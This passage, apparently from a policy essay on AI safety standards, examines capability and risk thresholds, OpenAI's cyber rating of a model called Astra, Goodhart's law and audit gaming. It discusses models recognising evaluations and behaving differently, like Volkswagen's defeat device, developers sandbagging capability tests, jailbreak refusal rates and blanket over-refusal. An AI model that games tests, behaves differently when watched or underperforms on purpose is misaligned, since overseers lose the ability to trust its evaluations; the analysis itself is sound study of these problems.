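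This threshold is easy to check from published scores and would work for all three companies. But a company could progress at four times the trend for a year without reaching it, gaining 36 months of extra progress, three times as much as either company's threshold implies. A limit on the total gained would catch this case. The index also can't show whether the acceleration came from AI or from buying more chips. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may call for more caution whatever its cause. That is reasonable, but a threshold that ignores the cause is not quite the one the companies wrote.

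### Adding tests of behaviour

A model's abilities don't determine how it behaves, so *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), an outside expert's study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a "dual trigger". The EU would combine tests of general ability with safety benchmarks to decide which models pose systemic risk and so face stricter duties under the AI Act. The safety benchmarks would test whether a model produces dangerous or deceptive output, and would cover the four risks that the Code of Practice always requires providers to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

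Vanschoren would save money by testing models in two tiers. All general-purpose models would go through cheap ability tests and a quick check for manipulation and loss of control. Only those that did well on the ability tests, showed warning signs or were meant for high-risk uses would go on to the expensive safety benchmarks.

The proposal could miss some of the models its safety benchmarks are meant to catch. One reason to add these benchmarks is that a model with modest general abilities can still be dangerous in one field. But a model whose danger lies in biology or hacking could fail to qualify for the second tier and never take the test that would have revealed it. Adding a short test for each of the four risks to the first tier would help if there are cheap tests that are good enough. Vanschoren admits that safety benchmarks are still immature and recommends reviewing them about every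 six months.

Capability and risk thresholds would be triggers for classifying a model. A model that did badly would be subject to more requirements, but it wouldn't automatically be barred from the market.

### The industry's objections

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) accepts that risk thresholds are the most directly linked to what matters, but argues that they are too hard to use at present. Aviation regulators can set a limit on catastrophic failures because they have accident data and understand how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable history, may fail in unprecedented ways, and interacts with society in ways that are hard to model. Setting a limit also involves contested value choices. The Forum prefers capability thresholds as a compromise,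 but concedes that they can fail to account for how people will use a model.

The objection about data is convincing for biology, where Anterola and colleagues had this problem. It is weaker for cybercrime, where there are records of losses, though estimates of AI's contribution are still rough. Koessler and colleagues' approach also makes a bad estimate less damaging, since the risk figure only helps to set the trigger.

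The objection about values applies to capability thresholds too. A company that adds safeguards only once a model can help novices has implicitly decided that the risk below that point is tolerable. Campos and colleagues similarly argue that developers already set a risk tolerance when they choose how much protection their safeguards should provide, but outsiders can't see what it is. Writing the tolerance down would let other people challenge it, though the choice would be no easier to make.

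Another problem is choosing what to compare the risk with. In a separate report, the Frontier Model Forum describes two options. A company can compare risk with its level at a fixed date, such as 2023, or count only the risk its model adds beyond what is already available. The second option allows "risk creep". Suppose each new model is allowed to raise the existing risk by up to 10%, and ten models in a row each raise it by 5%. None breaks the rule, but the risk ends up at 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times its starting level.

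A fixed baseline avoids this, but a company that sticks to one may lose business to less careful rivals. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model without comparable protection, provided this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk. Anthropic and Google have had similar clauses. The Forum's report says developers might be unable to sustain a fixed baseline without industry-wide or international standards, which is a good argument for having such standards.

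### Who should set the limit?

There is little disagreement in principle about who should set the risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set it through democratic procedures, as they do in aviation, and Koessler and colleagues also think regulators are best placed to do it. The Forum's report concludes that the final decision needs public debate and suitable institutions, and that companies can contribute by being open about their own thresholds. Hadfield and Clark's objection to technical committees that voters can't hold to account supports the same view.

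But governments have mostly not made the decision. Until they do, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish its risk tolerance, consult the public and justify any large departure from what other industries accept. This would be an improvement, but developers would still choose how much risk to impose on people who may never use their products.

A parliament could set the tolerable likelihood of a catastrophe, and a standards committee could then specify the tests. The committee would have more power than it seems, because it would also write the risk model that connects the tests to the limit. In the ransomware example, replacing 0.6 with 0.084 cuts the estimated harm by a factor of seven without changing the limit. If companies dominated the committee, they could loosen the limit in practice by choosing optimistic assumptions. The risk model should therefore be public, and someone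 independent of the developers should approve it.

### OpenAI's first "Critical" model

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which has already had practical consequences, if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

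In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out this level for a model called Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached it. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks that used them.

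The rating required stronger safeguards, both during development and before release, against people misusing Astra and against Astra acting without permission. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added monitoring that can stop a task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It had also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed the Hugging Face incident, not the rating. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

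Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The network had stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview beat in April, and its designers hadn't planted a way in. The institute describes the results as a rapid advance in cyber capability since April.

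Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. Twelve successes in 12 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 78% on this network, by the calculation used earlier for clean safety records. But a setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was defending the network, whereas a real company might detect the intrusion and respond.

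The institute also tested the models with their safeguards off, which is the right way to measure ability. The results are good evidence that the models belong above the trigger, but they don't help answer the harder question of whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough for release. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, but it doesn't attach a number to that phrase.

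OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests when testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the remaining 8.5% were a fair measure of exposure, OpenAI's other protections would have to stop about 82% of what gets past the refusals to reach Anterola and colleagues' target of 1.5%. They may well do so, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include a combined figure. The 1.5% target also may not be strict enough, since it was set for a less capable model.

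OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided that Astra had crossed it and judged its own safeguards sufficient. A standard could change each of these. Its cyber clause might look like this, with invented numbers:

- **Trigger.** With safeguards off and a fixed computing budget, the model completes a specified network at least once in 30 runs.
- **Safeguards test.** Before release, independent testers try to get forbidden help from the version that customers will use.
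- **Pass mark.** The testers show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed.
- **Consequence.** If the model fails, the developer may offer it only to vetted customers.

With 30 runs, a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 96% chance of setting off the trigger. The safeguards test would need about 300 attempts without success, by the rule of three. Even then, an attacker who could make 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The clause would therefore also have to require a test of how quickly the developer notices and blocks someone who keeps trying.

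## What happens to a fixed number once it is written into a standard?

A limit such as "fewer than 1 in 100 jailbreak attempts succeed" may work well when a committee publishes it but badly two years later. Developers may find ways to meet the number without making their models safer. Even if no developer games the number, the technology can change until it no longer separates the models that need attention from the rest. These two problems need different remedies. For instance, keeping a test secret makes gaming harder but doesn't help if the limit is out of date.

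### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. People now usually say that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this.

**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. A test score depends partly on how good a model is and partly on luck, such as which questions came up, so choosing models with high scores also means choosing lucky ones. Suppose that

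score = true quality + noise

and that quality and noise are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance. Take one standard deviation of true quality as the unit. If a model scores 2 units above average, its expected quality is

2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1

unit above average. The other unit is, on average, luck. The chance that its quality is really 2 units above average or more is only about 8%.

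*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, suggests that this is the easiest mechanism to deal with, because Bayes' theorem shows how much to discount a score. A committee that wants an expected quality of 2 can set the pass mark at 4. It can also average several tests. Averaging four tests with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a quarter, so an average score of 2 implies an expected quality of 2 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6.

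The calculation depends on the noise being normally distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage depends critically on how common very large errors are. With normal noise, a higher score still means higher expected quality, but the improvement is smaller than the score suggests. If very large errors are common enough, pushing the score higher can become useless or even harmful. Leaked answers could produce such errors, since a mediocre model exposed to them may outscore every model that was not.

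**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when people push a measure beyond the range in which it worked. Among ordinary chatbots, those that refuse a larger share of dangerous requests may well be safer. But a developer could reach a 100% refusal rate by making its chatbot refuse anything that mentions a virus, including legitimate questions from vaccine researchers and worried parents.

In **causal Goodhart**, the measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of programs that score a language model's answers during training, gives the example of length. Longer answers may often be better because they contain more information. If the scoring program rewards length itself, the model learns to write longer answers that are no better.

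**Adversarial Goodhart** involves someone whose goals differ from the regulator's. A developer can add public test questions to its training data, or build twenty versions of a model and submit one whose test score happens to be too high. Manheim and Garrabrant link this to Campbell's law, which holds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more others will try to corrupt it.

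If the fixed number is a capability threshold rather than a pass mark, developers have a reason to seek a low score instead of a high one. They could, for instance, test the model with weak tools or end the test early.

### A car that recognised its test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that detected when it was being tested. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected laboratory tests from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The emission controls worked fully only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

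The limit was sensible and the laboratories measured emissions correctly, but the cars' software could easily detect the test because the wheels turned on rollers while nobody steered. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions by testing cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's reviews, awareness of being tested influenced a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that in UK government tests Claude Opus 4.6, another 2026 model, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3%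 of interactions.

A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave better during it. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. Until someone measures that, it is hard to tell how much to discount a good result.

### Benchmarks that wore out

A fixed number can also go out of date without any cheating. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, the best model scored 8% in early 2025. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%. It could use tools, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is about three percentage points a month. If a committee had chosen 50% in early 2025 as the trigger for exceptional models, the trigger would now apply to models that are no longer exceptional.

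Extrapolating from earlier progress might not have helped the committee much. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general ability grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, suffered from both age and pressure to game it. Models have to fix real bugs in open-source software, and a program then tests their fixes. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older benchmark and kept 500. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

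OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. Others tested for features that the problem didn't specify.

Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that had never seen the answers could hardly be expected to score above about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%. OpenAI also found that Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and its own GPT-5.2 could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These account for about six percentage points, as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

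If a standard had required 90% on SWE-bench Verified, the models most likely to pass would have been those that had memorised the answers. The score was a good guide to skill at 40% but not near the top of the scale, which is an example of extremal Goodhart. OpenAI has a commercial interest in how people compare coding models, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

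Test procedures become outdated too. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into a simulated network called The Last Ones. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, no model it tested succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes). If a standard had fixed the budget at 10 million, every model would have appeared safe on that test. Anterola and colleagues' proposed cyber trigger has the same problem because it also fixes the computing budget.

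### Counting operations

The most prominent numbers in AI law are thresholds for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Compute is a crude sign of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet.

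The relationship between compute and ability has changed quickly. In early 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wasn't a 10²⁶-operation model but that future models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said most Claude models released that year had still used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits better algorithms. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) writes that the figure includes later stages of training. Someone replied that the largest Claude models may still have exceeded 10²⁶.

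Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that relying only on a trigger at 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss capable models, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said this reliance had already left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the trigger for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs, although it expects to be affected more than most of its competitors.

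A lower trigger would help for a while. Suppose, using an invented rate, that better methods each year cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of what it was the year before. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take a ninth of that in two years, or slightly over 10²⁵. A trigger of 10²⁵ would therefore cover that ability for about two years longer than a trigger of 10²⁶.

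Other single numbers have a similar weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace their progress partly by limiting pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Radar Digital reports that three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, while o3 scored 149.

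The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for good results. Kaplan warns that developers who face a limit on loss alone might do more reinforcement learning, which could create its own safety risks. Developers could then stay within the limit while their models became more capable and possibly harder to control.

### How long it takes to change a number

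An outdated number does less harm if someone can change it quickly, but the process for making formal standards is slow. A harmonised standard took 6.1 years on average from the Commission's request to citation in the Official Journal, according to 2024 data in CEN and CENELEC's *CEN CENELEC follow up to IMCO structured dialogue with EVP Séjourné*. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8% to 74.2% in less than a third of that time.

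The Commission proposed a reform on 6 October 2026. It estimates that clearer deadlines and other changes would cut the average to four years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Companies could also use interim documents to help show conformity while a full standard is being prepared. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree, and four years would still be slow for AI.

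The EU can change its compute threshold faster than California can. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them.

| Change | Who decides | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A new harmonised standard | Standards bodies, then the Commission | 6.1 years on average |
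| The same under the proposed reform | Standards bodies, then the Commission | 4 years on average, by the Commission's estimate |
| A new EU compute trigger | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting and consultation, then three months for objections, which they can extend to six |
| A new compute trigger in California | The legislature | As long as it takes to pass a law |

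These averages describe new standards. A revision that changes one number should be quicker, but it may still have to wait for citation. CEN and CENELEC report that the Commission took 0.9 years on average for that step and had cut this to 0.7 years in 2026. Even if a committee agreed on a new number immediately, companies might wait about eight months before it gave them any legal protection.

### Making a number harder to game

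NIST's face recognition tests are the best example of a **hidden test set**, since developers submit software without seeing the images. Secrecy makes the answers much harder to memorise, which is why OpenAI now favours privately written benchmarks. But somebody has to write new questions and guard them, and OpenAI calls the approach "resource-intensive". Secrecy also makes mistakes in the test harder to find. Outsiders can examine SWE-bench Verified's public tests, whereas a company that failed a secret test would have trouble showing that the test was wrong.

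Replacing the questions regularly limits the damage from leaks, but the new set may be harder. Testers can adjust for this by running an unchanged reference model on both sets. If it scores 70% on the old set and 64% on the new one, a pass mark of 80% should probably drop to about 74%. But neither keeping the questions secret nor replacing them helps much if a model can detect from their style that it is being tested.

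**Using several measures** makes it harder to improve one number at the expense of everything else. The IDx-DR trial set separate targets for sensitivity and specificity. Anthropic proposes a similar mix of measures for pacing AI development: a model's final abilities, its ability to escape monitoring and its share of the work on new AI systems. Independent evaluators with access to the laboratories would take part.

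More tests also mean more false alarms. If each of five independent tests wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, the model has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of failing at least one. Averaging the scores avoids this, but an excellent result on one test can then hide a dangerous one on another. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that using several metrics together produces much the same dynamics as using one.

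**Monitoring after release** is the best defence against products that recognise tests, because it observes them in real use rather than in a simulation of it. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU added road tests with portable instruments to its approval procedure for new types of car. From September 2017, new types could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in these tests. Despite this generous allowance, diesels approved under the new rules have generally been much cleaner on the road than their predecessors.

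For AI, a developer could check a random sample of real sessions for the failures that the laboratory test measured. This costs money and raises privacy problems, especially when the customer is a hospital or a law firm. It also finds failures only after they happen, which may be acceptable for a wrong line of code but not for help with a biological weapon.

### Keeping a number up to date

A limit can update automatically if it is **relative to a baseline**. Vehicle regulators compare automated cars with careful human drivers, and a medical standard could require a tool to be at least as good as the best one already on sale. Relative limits need reliable data on the baseline, and they work much better as pass marks for quality than as thresholds for danger. If a law regulated only the ten most capable models, a model that can help to make a weapon would no longer be regulated once ten better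 ones appeared, even though it would be just as dangerous.

If the numbers are in a quickly revised annex, a committee can update the limits while keeping the definitions and test methods stable. Technical rules can change fairly fast. For example, the speed permitted under UN Regulation No. 157 more than doubled within two years of the regulation taking effect. But for a harmonised standard, the wait for citation removes much of the advantage. A delegated act, or a list kept by a public testing body, would be faster.

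Changing a limit quickly has drawbacks. Small companies, trade unions and consumer groups may not have time to respond to a change that takes three months, and a company can't redesign a product every time the limit changes. Lobbyists may also find it easier to get a limit relaxed. One solution is to allow quick changes that make a rule stricter but require the full procedure for relaxing it, although a limit that turned out to be too strict would then stay in force longer.

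An **expiry date** forces drafters to decide whether to keep or change the number. The EU already limits safety management certificates for makers of automated vehicles to three years. Three years looks too long for AI benchmarks, since SWE-bench Verified lasted only half that time. The drafters also have to decide what happens if nobody agrees on a new number in time, which is likely given how late the AI Act's standards have been. If the limit lapses, companies that want no limit have a reason to delay agreement. It would be safer to keep the old limit in force and let certificates under it expire, so that products need a new assessment.

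The most promising combination is probably a stable method in the standard, a secret test set that an independent body replaces about once a year, and a number that a regulator can change without revising the whole standard. Someone would have to fund the independent body indefinitely.

### Can companies game an audit?

A standard without pass marks can have the same problems, because an auditor also relies on proxies, such as a thick risk file or the minutes of a safety meeting.

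The four mechanisms apply here as well. A company may pass an audit because the auditor happened to sample its best files. A risk register with 40 entries may be better than one with 5, but the entry that matters may be hard to find in a register with 4,000. Well-run companies tend to keep good records, but making a badly run company keep records may only add to its paperwork. In the adversarial case, a company falsifies its documents, as PIP did.

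Recent proposals to slow AI development would have auditors check how much of a company's computing power goes into making models more capable, but a company could cheat by relabelling that work as safety research. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want categories that still work when companies reframe their activities to avoid them. Westover and Sheffield would therefore rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

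Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, argue that the basic version of their audit wouldn't withstand this kind of pressure. They think additional measures could keep the error at about 6%. That would be good enough to detect a large shift of resources, but it is their own estimate of their scheme's performance.

Audits have one advantage over published tests because the auditor can change the questions. It is much harder to prepare for an auditor who arrives unannounced, picks the files and interviews junior staff than for one who follows a known checklist. But two auditors who ask their own questions may reach different verdicts on the same company. A published checklist would make their verdicts more consistent but also easier to game.

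Gaming an audit can also take longer to notice than gaming a benchmark. OpenAI's engineers had scores to investigate and tests to inspect, so they could show that SWE-bench Verified was failing. PIP's audits produced no measurements of the implants, and the company kept passing them for ten years.
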